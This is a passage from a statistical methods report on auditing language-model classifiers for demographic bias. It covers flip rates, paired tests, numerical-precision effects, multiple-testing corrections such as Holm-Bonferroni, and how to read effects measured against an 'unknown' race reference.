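Both remedies can change the size of a demographic effect. Suppose a model gives its label in a single token and flags one version of a text with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.40. At temperature zero it would never flag either version, and the 10-point effect would disappear. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, it would never flag the first version and always flag the second, so the 10-point effect would become 100 points. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature for an audit if the deployed system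 runs at a higher one, as do Bellibatlu and colleagues.

Majority voting has a milder form of the same problem. With five runs, label probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 become 0.16 and 0.32, which enlarges the effect from 10 percentage points to about 15. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 become about 0.001 and 0.009, which shrinks the effect from 5 points to less than 1. Averaging the labels from repeated runs is safer because it reduces noise while keeping the effect at its true size.

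### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that an effect can exist even when the flip rate is similar to the instability floor.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that a model flags two versions of a text, with one independent run of each. The labels differ if the model flags only the first version or only the second, so

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁.

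The floor is 2p₀(1 − p₀) for one version and 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the other. Their average is

average floor = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁².

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁, which is the square of the difference between the two probabilities. Therefore

expected flip rate = average floor + (p₁ − p₀)².

If the two label probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The expected flip rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46, so an effect of 10 percentage points raises the flip rate by only 1 point. A 3-point effect would raise it by less than a tenth of a point, which no realistic audit could detect.

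Measuring the floor on only one version can hide a real effect. If the reference category is the version with probability 0.40, its floor is 0.48, which is higher than the flip rate of 0.46. The auditor should measure the floor on both versions.

The runs being compared also have to use seeds in the same way. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, and some software lets the user set it. Two versions of a text that share a seed will often receive the same label for that reason alone. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of repeated runs with different seeds. Changing the stated race or sex changed the decision in 5.7% of pairs with the same seed and 19.3% of pairs with different seeds. Only the 19.3% can be compared with the 17.9% floor, because both were measured with different seeds.

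### Why the test needs a direction

A signed paired test uses the direction of each label change, which the flip rate ignores. With one run per version, the usual choice is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose labels differ. If the cue has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to change in either direction. Under that assumption, the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It is the same as the sign-flip test when every difference is −1, 0 or +1.

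Suppose each of 1,000 texts has a 0.30 probability of being flagged in one version and 0.40 in the other. On average, the labels will differ in 460 pairs, with only the higher-probability version flagged in 280 and only the other version flagged in 180. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. But the flip rate of 46% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the auditor could not distinguish it from the chance floor of 45%.

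The signed test still needs a reasonable number of texts. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a cue raised the probability of a "yes" by 10 percentage points in every case. They based the starting probabilities on their clinical agent and ran each version once. The last column shows the results when the cue instead raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half.

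| Cases | Effect detected, same direction in all cases | Effect detected, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

A signed test cannot detect effects that cancel out, no matter how many cases are added. To find them, the auditor can run both versions of each text repeatedly and distinguish texts whose labels consistently shift in one direction from those whose labels vary at random. The auditor can also identify in advance the groups of texts likely to show an effect, such as notes that mention alcohol, and test each group separately.

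### The same model on different hardware

Confidence intervals account for the choice of texts and the variation between runs, but not for changes to the system. A provider can, for example, run the same model with different numerical precision, meaning that it keeps more or fewer digits in each calculation. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether this alone could change the result of a fairness audit. They compared how often models selected people from different groups in real records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, rather than altering demographic terms in a text.

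Small changes in numerical precision made little difference. The researchers first scored the records with a 4-billion-parameter model in 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic changed none of its 204,204 decisions. A faster format called TF32 changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. None of these changes affected the conclusion of any planned test.

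Heavier rounding had a larger effect. When a 24-billion-parameter model classified employment status, running it with a common 8-bit method raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points. Because the researchers had set a tolerance of 5 points, this change turned a failed audit into a pass.

Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer. When they adjusted its threshold so that it selected as many people as before, the gap was 5.41 points and it failed again. The original result was also uncertain, because its 95% interval (4.3 to 7.0 points) included the tolerance. At the thresholds they had fixed in advance, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had an interval that included the tolerance. In an exploratory check with a different threshold, however, using 8-bit numbers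 reversed one verdict whose interval lay entirely above the tolerance.

The rise from 45% to 54% is more worrying for a counterfactual audit. If an auditor labels all the women's versions on Monday and all the men's versions on Tuesday, and the provider changes the precision overnight, a shift of 9 percentage points could look like an effect of sex. That shift would be larger than any effect in the Boston audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a sign that such changes happen when one commercial service reported 48 different system identifiers over 400 requests.

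An auditor can guard against changes in the system by sending the versions in random order and recording the time of each request, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend. Any change then affects all groups about equally. If a police force might run the model in several formats, the auditor can repeat the audit in each. Zhang and Chu suggest reporting the range of results across formats separately from the confidence interval, because a result can be the same in every format and still rest on too few texts.

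## How does Holm-Bonferroni correction work, and which tests belong in it?

A p-value below 0.05 is reasonable evidence of an effect if the auditor ran only one test. An audit of several models, labels and demographic groups produces dozens of p-values, and a few will probably fall below 0.05 even if no cue has any effect. Relins and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction to limit these false positives.

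### How false alarms accumulate

When a cue has no effect, a test at the 0.05 level still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. With m independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ.

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests considered together. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, each with a 5% significance threshold, the rate is 26% for 6 tests. It is 54% for 15 tests, as Lazic (2021) calculates in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, and 99.4% for 100, the example in Pawitan and Sjölander's *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020). For 120 tests it is 99.8%, and on average six of them would be significant by chance.

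The tests in an audit are rarely independent. In a Boston regression, all four race effects are measured against the same texts with race unknown, so an unusually high flag rate in those texts would make all four effects look negative. The average number of false positives among 120 tests is still six, but they tend to occur together. A correction for audits therefore has to work however the tests are related.

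### Holm's procedure

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). If m₀ of the m tested cues have no effect, each of those m₀ has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive is at most m₀ × 0.05/m, which cannot exceed 0.05.

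This threshold is stricter than necessary when some of the effects are real. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed it step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is no larger than that, declare the effect significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
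4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That effect and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

The proof uses Boole's inequality. If m₀ cues have no effect, the chance that any of them has a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. So at least 95% of the time, all of their p-values are above 0.05/m₀. In that case, when the procedure first reaches a cue without an effect, every effect it has already declared significant is real. At least m₀ tests therefore remain, counting the current one, so the current threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The cue's p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops without a false positive.

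This argument holds regardless of how the tests are related or how many effects are real. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends the reasoning to a broad class of stepwise procedures. However, the argument assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. If a regression treats ten labels of the same text as independent evidence, its p-values will be too small, and Holm's procedure does not correct this.

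Holm's procedure finds every effect that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten tests have no effect, four have very large effects and two have moderate effects of three standard errors. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time.

### Six p-values

Suppose that one regression for one label gives the six invented p-values below, each for a comparison with "unknown".

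| Effect | p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.006 |
| Hispanic | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.045 |
| Asian | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.048 |
| Male | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.060 |
| White | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.40 |
| Female | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 0.60 |

Without correction, four effects are significant. Bonferroni compares all six p-values with 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and keeps only the effect for "Black". Holm's procedure keeps the effects for "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian". It stops at "male", because the p-value of 0.020 is above the threshold of 0.0167.

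Readers can compare each adjusted p-value in the last column directly with 0.05. Aickin and Gensler (1996) promoted this format in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggesting that researchers had neglected Holm's better method because it was not expressed in p-values. The auditor calculates the column by multiplying the smallest p-value by 6, the next by 5, and so on down to 1. An adjusted p-value may not be smaller than the one above it. If the p-value for "male" were 0.013, multiplying it by 3 would give 0.039, which the auditor would raise to 0.048 to match "Asian".

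### Limiting the share of false positives

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false positive. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of false positives among the effects declared significant. They call this expected share the false discovery rate, and they count the share as zero when no effect is declared significant.

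Their procedure starts from the largest p-value. With p-values in ascending order, it looks for the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × 0.05,

where i is the position in the list, and declares that effect and all those with smaller p-values significant. The six thresholds in the example are 0.0083, 0.0167, 0.0250, 0.0333, 0.0417 and 0.0500. The p-values of 0.60 and 0.20 are above theirs, but 0.020 is below 0.0333, so the procedure keeps four effects, including the one for "male" that Holm's procedure drops.

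The two goals can lead to different conclusions. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, in which one family contained 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. That is above Holm's threshold for the fourth test, 0.05/12 or 0.0042, but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, 4 × 0.05/15 or 0.0133, so the difference is significant only under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

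Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to some forms of positive dependence. These include comparisons of many treatments with a single control, which resemble comparisons of several races with "unknown". For other forms of dependence, the paper gives a more conservative version that divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With six tests the divisor is 2.45, and only the effect for "Black" would remain significant.

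Whether to control the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how the auditor will use the results. Benjamini and Hochberg consider familywise control important when a single false positive would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to an auditor who will report that a model is biased if any effect is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate for screening, where researchers follow up significant results and can tolerate a few false leads.

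The number of tests in a family can matter more than the correction method. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* applied Holm's procedure to the seven comparisons with White men within each combination of configuration, case set, cue and outcome. It also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 1,386 comparisons in its second study. A few differences remained significant after Holm's procedure but none did after the study-wide correction, even though Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient than Holm when both are applied to the same family.

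### Comparisons with a shared reference

Dunnett's test, introduced in 1955, compares several groups with one reference group. Every difference contains the same reference average, so the differences tend to rise and fall together. If the group averages are independent and equally variable, half the variance of each difference comes from the reference, and any two differences have a correlation of 0.5. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this correlation, so it is slightly too strict.

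Dunnett's test uses the correlation to find a critical value, c. If no group truly differs from the reference, the largest difference, measured in standard errors, exceeds c 5% of the time. For four races compared with "unknown" in a large sample, c is about 2.44. The critical value is 2.50 with Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction.

The gain is small, and the gain from Holm's stepwise approach can be larger. Holm gives an example with nine treatments, one control and four observations of each, in which the classical Dunnett test requires a difference of 2.54 standard errors for every comparison. Holm's procedure requires 2.71 for the first comparison, 2.54 for the fourth and 1.70 for the last. A stepwise version of Dunnett's test has both advantages, starting at 2.54 and ending at 1.70.

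The classical Dunnett test also assumes groups of equal size with equal variance. It does not directly fit a family that includes several models, or the Boston regressions, which have one reference for race and another for sex. Holm's procedure is the safer default because it needs only the p-values. Dunnett's test is most useful when the auditor has one label and one reference and wants confidence intervals that match the test, which extend c standard errors either side of each estimate.

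Tests that compare several groups with the same reference group are not independent, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't change that. For example, Llama 70B flagged homelessness significantly less often for all four named races than for "unknown". All four effects depended on the same "unknown" texts, so a reader shouldn't count them as four independent findings.

### Which tests form a family

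Relins and colleagues write that they adjusted the p-values "across all models and demographic characteristics tested", but they do not state the number of tests. If the family covers all five configurations, four labels and six effects, it contains 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 tests, and the smallest p-value must be no larger than 0.05/120, or about 0.00042, for any effect to be significant.

If 0.001, the smallest of the six p-values in the example, were also the smallest in such a family, none of the six would pass. Holm's procedure would stop at the first step because 0.001 is above 0.00042. For 0.001 to pass, at least 70 other effects would have to pass first, because the threshold reaches 0.05/50, or 0.001, only after 70 have passed.

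The next table shows the consequences for an audit with the Boston design. The fourth column gives the number of narratives needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the earlier example, where "Black" removes the flag from 3% of narratives. It uses the threshold for the smallest p-value. The last column assumes independent tests and no real effects.

| Family | Tests in each family | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Narratives needed | Chance of any false positive in the audit |
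|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.05 | about 260 | 99.8% |
| One configuration and one label | 6 | 0.0083 | about 400 | 63% |
| One configuration, all labels | 24 | 0.0021 | about 500 | 22% |
| Whole audit | 120 | 0.00042 | about 620 | 5% |

The argument for one large family is that readers see the audit as a whole. If the researchers would highlight a striking effect from any of the 120 tests, then any of them could have produced the headline result. Lazic warns that researchers can choose their families freely, and that splitting the tests into many small families weakens the protection against false positives. If the 120 tests in the Boston design were split into 20 families of six, the audit would more often than not yield at least one false positive.

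The argument for treating each deployed classifier as its own family is that a police force would use only one configuration. Whether GPT-4o treats notes about Black people differently does not depend on how many Llama configurations the researchers tested. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a similar puzzle, in which a research group tests ten patient characteristics and finds none significant after correction. The group then shares its data on one characteristic with a second group, which tests only that one and finds a significant effect.

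Mathematics alone can't determine which tests belong in a family. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, compares the choice to setting a sample size or significance level, which also requires judgement but can be done in a principled way. For an audit, the most defensible rule is to include the tests that bear on the claim being made. A decision about deploying GPT-4o with the codebook prompt calls for a family of 24 tests, while a general claim that language models show little demographic bias in this task calls for all 120.

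The auditor should fix the family before seeing the labels, so that its size can't be chosen to suit the result. Researchers who want a publishable finding may prefer a small family. A company auditing its own product has an incentive to add models or labels, because a larger family makes it harder for any effect to reach significance. A p-value of 0.001 would pass in a family of 24 tests but could fail in a family of 120.

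An auditor can also name one primary comparison in advance, such as "Black" against "White" for homelessness, and test it at the full 0.05 level. Pawitan and Sjölander note that this is accepted practice in clinical trials. But naming tests in advance doesn't by itself remove the need for correction. An auditor who lists all 120 tests in advance, treats them as equally important and runs each at the 0.05 level will still get six false positives on average when no cue has an effect.

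However the family is defined, it must include the tests that were not significant. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) measured whether descriptions such as "Black female" changed the probability that a language model trained on hospital notes assigned to words such as "agitated" or "refused". The paper lists 17 significant findings and reports that all of them survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The largest p-values among them are 0.050. All 17 could pass only if the family contained no other tests, so the correction was applied after the significant results had been picked out.

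Soetan's word lists and seven comparison groups allow for up to 119 tests. In a family of that size, only about three of the 17 findings would remain significant, all about how likely the model is to write that Black patients "requested" or "agreed" to something. Lazic describes a simple check, which Steinfatt proposed in 1979, that divides the number of false positives expected by chance by the number of significant results. Here, about 6 false positives are expected and 17 results are significant, so chance could account for roughly a third of the findings.

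A large family also raises the minimum number of base texts. The pain audit's set of six cases has a minimum sign-flip p-value of 0.031, which becomes 0.22 when multiplied by seven, so no result from those cases could be significant under Holm's procedure over seven comparisons. A family of 120 tests requires at least 13 base texts whose labels change, even if all the changes go in the same direction, because 2/2¹² is above the threshold of 0.05/120, or about 0.00042.

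### The case for no correction

Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) rejects routine correction because reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real effects. The paper also objects to the "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data, because empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. It argues that researchers should explore promising leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

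These objections partly apply to a text audit. Replacing a word changes the model's internal numbers, so an effect of exactly zero is implausible. The two errors may also do unequal harm, since a false alarm leads to another round of testing, while a missed effect could distort official statistics for years. Pawitan and Sjölander likewise conclude that the balance between the two errors depends on the context.

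Frane replies that correction does not assume that every effect is zero. If just two cues have no effect, the chance of a false positive without correction is close to 10%. Holm's proof covers any mixture of real and absent effects, so an auditor can draw conclusions about individual effects. Even if every effect is real, an estimate from a limited sample can have the wrong size or sign. Frane recommends a larger sample to reduce missed effects.

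A larger sample is unusually easy to obtain here because the Boston researchers had 32,218 narratives and used 100 in the audit. They could use the first audit to select candidate effects with a lenient rule, then test only those on several hundred new narratives. For GPT-4o's two notable effects on alcohol dependence, the second family would contain two tests, and the smaller p-value would only need to be 0.025 or less. This approach avoids most of the missed effects that concern Rothman without presenting chance findings as established.

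### Estimates and intervals after correction

Holm-Bonferroni correction changes which effects count as significant, but not the estimates or their ordinary confidence intervals. For example, an effect of −3 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval of −5.0 to −1.0 and a p-value of 0.0027. If that is the smallest of 120 p-values, the Holm-adjusted value is 0.32, so the effect is not significant after correction even though its interval excludes zero.

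This mismatch can arise in the Boston paper's chart of the effects. The chart marks in red the effects that remain significant after correction, but the caption describes the horizontal lines only as 95% confidence intervals. An effect whose line excludes zero can therefore be not significant after correction. In a set of 120 such intervals, about six would be expected to miss the true value. As Frane points out, reporting intervals instead of p-values therefore does not avoid the problem of multiple tests.

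An auditor can widen the intervals so that there is at least a 95% chance that all 120 include their true values. Bonferroni intervals extend 3.53 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives −6.5 to +0.5 in this example. Holm points out that his stepwise procedure cannot make intervals built this way narrower than Bonferroni's. An effect can therefore be significant under Holm's procedure while its Bonferroni interval includes zero, as would happen with the p-value of 0.009 in the family of six. The clearest solution is to report both kinds of interval and label them.

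Estimates that pass a strict threshold also tend to exaggerate the true effect. If the true effect is −3 points and the standard error is 1, an estimate has to be below −3.53 for its p-value to be significant as the smallest of 120. Only about 30% of audits would produce such an estimate, and in those audits it would average −4.2. Lazic therefore prefers to shrink the estimates instead of adjusting the p-values. For example, if true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, shrinkage would halve an estimate of −3 points to −1.5, because the effects would vary as much as the errors.

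An effect that is not significant after correction may still be real. In the example, the unshrunk estimate is still −3 points, and the data are compatible with an effect of −5 points. Likewise, the small number of significant effects in the Boston audit is not evidence that the remaining effects are zero. To show that an effect is negligible, the auditor has to choose a margin in advance and use an equivalence test, which can rule out effects larger than that margin.

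## What does an effect measured against "unknown" mean?

Every effect in the Boston audit compares a stated race or sex with "unknown", so none of them is a difference between two groups of people. For example, when Llama 70B labeled homelessness with the custom prompt, stating any of the four races lowered the chance of a flag, by between 2.07 and 3.44 percentage points. Because stating any of the other three races also lowered the chance, the 3.44-point drop alone doesn't show that the model misses homelessness among people of that race in particular.

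The largest gap between any two stated races is 3.44 − 2.07 = 1.37 points, or about 4 of the 300 texts for each race. The average of the four effects is larger. Relins and colleagues give only the smallest and largest effects in the text, but the other two lie between them, so the average must be between 2.4 and 3.1 points.

The main pattern is therefore a mention effect, a difference between texts that state a race and texts that do not. Relins and colleagues interpret it the same way. They report a similar but more scattered pattern for both homelessness and alcohol dependence when Llama 8B is used with the custom prompt.

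### Comparing two stated groups

An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats Black and White people differently has to compare those two groups directly. Let p̄ be the average probability of a flag when every text describes a person of the given race. Subtracting one average marginal effect from the other removes "unknown":

AME(Black) − AME(White) = (p̄_Black − p̄_unknown) − (p̄_White − p̄_unknown) = p̄_Black − p̄_White.

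The standard error of this contrast is

SE(contrast) = √[SE(Black)² + SE(White)² − 2 Cov(Black, White)].

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the errors in the two estimates move together, which they do because both estimates contain p̄_unknown. Suppose each effect has a standard error of 0.8 points and their correlation is 0.5, the value used in Dunnett's test. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the standard error of the contrast is also 0.8 points. An auditor who left out the covariance would get a standard error of 1.13 points and might miss a real gap.

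Checking which effects are significant, without doing this calculation, can lead to wrong conclusions. The next table gives an example with two invented classifiers, using the same standard errors and correlation. Effects are in percentage points.

| | Black, relative to unknown | White, relative to unknown | Black, relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | −2.4 (p = 0.003) | −1.2 (p = 0.13) | −1.2 (p = 0.13) |
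| Classifier 2 | −1.2 (p = 0.13) | +1.2 (p = 0.13) | −2.4 (p = 0.003) |

With the first classifier, the effect for "Black" is significant and the effect for "White" is not, yet there is little evidence that the two effects differ. With the second, neither effect is significant, but the two effects clearly differ from each other.

The Boston paper gives no covariances, so readers cannot calculate these standard errors from its chart. Anyone with the labels can refit the regression with "White" as the reference, or take the paired difference between the Black and White versions of each narrative. The paired difference needs no covariance because it doesn't use the "unknown" version.

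The published homelessness figures allow a rough estimate of whether the gap between two races is significant. An effect of 2.07 points can remain significant after correction for 120 tests only if it is at least about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is at most about 0.6. If the 1.37-point gap between the races also has a standard error of 0.6, it is 2.3 standard errors from zero. That exceeds the 1.96 required for a pair of races chosen in advance, but not the 2.64 required for the largest of six possible pairs under a Bonferroni correction.

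The true standard error could be smaller than 0.6, or larger if the regression treated repeated labels as independent. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether Llama 70B treats the four races differently at all.

### Noise in the shared reference

All four race effects are measured against the same "unknown" texts, so an unusually high flag rate in those texts would lower all four together. Four effects with the same sign are therefore only weak evidence that race affects the label. If race had no effect and the five categories were equally noisy, "unknown" would have the highest flag rate in a fifth of audits and the lowest in another fifth, so the four effects would share a sign in 40% of audits. Four independent effects would share a sign in only 12.5%. With seven groups compared with one reference, the figures are 25% and 1.6%.

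*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that when only a name indicated race and sex, Ministral 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B both recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other groups than for White men. The differences ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The researchers did not count this agreement as evidence, because a few unusual answers about White men would produce the same pattern.

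The wording of the reference can have the same effect as noise. In the same audit, Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for all seven groups than for White men. The White men had two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them:

| White man's name | Average difference for the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Pairs in which the other patient's rating was higher | Pairs in which it was lower |
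|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Baker | +0.133 | 13.3% | 0% |
| Todd Walsh | +0.010 | 3.8% | 2.9% |

If the audit had used only the name Greg Baker, its results would have suggested that the model treats a White man's pain as less serious than everyone else's. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they present this as a hypothesis.

Random noise probably doesn't explain the Boston homelessness result, provided the p-values are sound, because each effect's standard error already includes the noise in the "unknown" labels. Llama 8B also showed a similar pattern in separate runs. But both models labelled the same "unknown" texts, so odd wording in those texts could have affected both.

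### Why stating a race might lower the flag rate

One possible explanation is that a note without the person's race describes that person less fully. The model may associate sparse descriptions with people whom officers could not identify, and such people may be more likely to be homeless. If so, any added detail, not only race, would lower the flag rate.

Unusual wording is another possibility, and it depends on how GPT-4o wrote the "unknown" versions. If it left race out, the versions that state a race would be the less typical ones, since neither of the two narratives printed in the paper mentions race. If it wrote "a person of unknown race", the "unknown" versions would be less typical. The paper lists "unknown" among the race descriptors but does not quote any of the rewritten texts. The released file of counterfactual versions should show which wording GPT-4o used.

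Pronouns are a more plausible explanation for an effect of sex than for an effect of race. Removing a person's sex usually changes "he" or "she" to "they", which could also refer to several people or to the officers. But every race category, including "unknown", has one female version, one male version and one of unknown sex, so the pronouns should balance out across races unless GPT-4o also removed other details when it removed the race.

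The model may also treat a stated race as evidence, although nothing in the instructions suggests that it should. Relins and colleagues' codebook bases the homelessness label on signs such as bedding, large amounts of belongings, an unkempt appearance and contact with homelessness services. However, the models did not always follow instructions. When the researchers read Llama 8B's explanations for some of its substance misuse labels, the explanations sometimes cited alcohol, which the prompt had ruled out.

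If Llama 70B were applying racial stereotypes about homelessness, the four races would probably have clearly different effects. All four lowered the flag rate by similar amounts, which suggests a cause that all race terms share. One speculative explanation is that phrases like "Black male" and "White male" resemble the start of a suspect description, so a race term might make a note look more like a crime report than a welfare check.

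All five configurations labelled the same 1,500 texts, and Relins and colleagues found no consistent pattern across them. If GPT-4o had accidentally added signs of homelessness to the "unknown" versions, all five would probably have flagged those versions more often. The two configurations with the clearest mention effects both used a custom prompt, so the prompt may be part of the cause.

### Controls that separate the explanations

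Bellibatlu and colleagues designed their audit of clinical decisions to avoid some of these ambiguities. Each patient description has a fixed set of slots for characteristics such as race, age and insurance, and every version fills every slot, with the same number of words. They adopted this rule after an earlier design mixed up the effect of a patient's limited English with the effect of differently constructed text. Their software also provides three control versions: an exact repeat, a version with a sham characteristic, and a version with a rare word.

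An auditor could adapt these ideas to the homelessness result:

| Explanation | Extra versions to label | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Replace the race with an irrelevant detail, such as "left-handed" | The irrelevant detail lowers the flag rate about as much as a race does |
| Unusual wording | Express "unknown" in several ways: no mention, "race not recorded", a redaction mark | The flag rate depends on which wording the text uses |
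| Changed pronouns | Keep "he" or "she" fixed and change only the race term | The effect of stating a race disappears |
| Race treated as evidence | Add an instruction to disregard race | The instruction removes the effect, and the irrelevant detail has none |

An effect measured against "unknown" may combine the effect of adding any detail with an effect specific to race. Suppose the model flags 40% of texts with no stated race, 38% with "left-handed" added and 37% with a stated race. Adding any detail would then account for 2 points of the 3-point drop, and something specific to race would account for the remaining point.

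The last control adds an instruction, which creates a new labelling configuration and may change the labels for other reasons. The auditor should therefore run it on the "unknown" versions as well and check whether the gap closes. Reading the model's notes for references to race is easier but less reliable, because, as Relins and colleagues caution, such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its label.

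### When "unknown" is the right comparison

"Unknown" is still worth including, because many real records do not state a person's race. Information can also be lost before a model classifies a record. Before the UK police logs in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* left the police force, software removed every word that was not on an approved list. This removed 81,098 of about 1.18 million words (6.9%), and the model classified what remained.

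The effect relative to "unknown" shows what would happen if a police force removed race from its notes before classifying them. For Llama 70B with the custom prompt, removing race would raise the rate of homelessness flags by about 2 to 3.4 points in texts like those in the audit. The "unknown" versions should look like the records the force will use. If its software leaves a visible mark in place of a deleted word, the audit texts should contain the same mark.

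A mention effect can also create a gap between groups when officers state race more often for one group than for another. Suppose that stating any race lowers the flag rate by 3 points, and that officers state race in 80% of notes about Black people and 30% of notes about White people. On average, the flag rate falls by 2.4 points for Black people and 0.9 points for White people. This creates a 1.5-point gap, even though the words "Black" and "White" have the same effect on the model's output.

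Such differences are plausible if American writers often leave "White" unstated, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest. Redaction could have a similar effect if an approved list included common racial terms but not rarer ones.

Relins and colleagues are right that their homelessness result does not indicate that the stated races were treated differently in the audit texts. To find out whether the effect would produce unequal results in practice, an auditor would also need to count how often the original narratives mention each race.

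### A large medical audit with many labels

The difference between a mention effect and a gap between groups also matters for a much larger audit, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed in the patient's social or demographic description but not in the clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes the study for a general audience.

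The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for a reference group. They also recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. According to the summary, these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

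Bellibatlu and colleagues count 31 demographic labels in the study, which would leave one version of each case without a label. If that version is the reference, the effect for "Black" includes any effect of adding a label at all, so it is not a Black–White difference. The income result does not have this problem because it compares patients whose income is always stated, so an effect shared by all labels would cancel out.

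The researchers also repeated 100 of the cases five times on all nine models and found no significant differences between the repetitions. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, overall rates can be stable even when answers for individual cases often change.

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's, and more on several measures. An unlabelled control is especially useful when there are so many labels, because the auditor can estimate the mention effect by comparing the average across all labels with the control, and then examine how each label departs from that average.

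### Other references

An auditor mainly interested in differences between groups can choose a reference other than "unknown". The pain audit used White men, which directly addresses the concern that other patients receive worse care than White men. But every comparison then depends on one combination of race and sex. In the Boston design, only 100 texts describe a White man, while 300 leave the race unknown. Any peculiarity of the word "White", or of a name such as Greg Baker, would also affect every result.

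Averaging comparisons reduces this dependence. The pain audit also subtracted the results for White patients from those for each minority group, separately for women and men, and then averaged the two differences. White women were therefore part of the reference too. This works best if race has a similar effect for both sexes, since averaging would hide opposite effects.

A third option is to compare each group with the average of all the stated groups, as Kohankhaki and colleagues did. This avoids treating any single group as the norm, and the average is less noisy than one group because it draws on more texts. With four equally noisy groups, the standard error is 39% smaller than in a comparison with one group. But the effect also shrinks, because each group is part of the average it is compared with.

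Suppose "Black" lowers the flag rate by 4 points and the other three races have no effect. The average effect is −1 point, so relative to that average, the effect of "Black" is −3 and the effect of each other race is +1. A reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier favours the other three groups. Adding a fifth group to the audit would change all the figures. The auditor should also leave "unknown" out of the average, or the mention effect will influence every result.

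An omnibus test avoids the choice of reference by asking whether there are any differences among the groups at all. For the Boston data, an auditor could fit two regressions. The smaller one has a single coefficient for "race stated", and the larger one has a separate coefficient for each of the four races. The test statistic is

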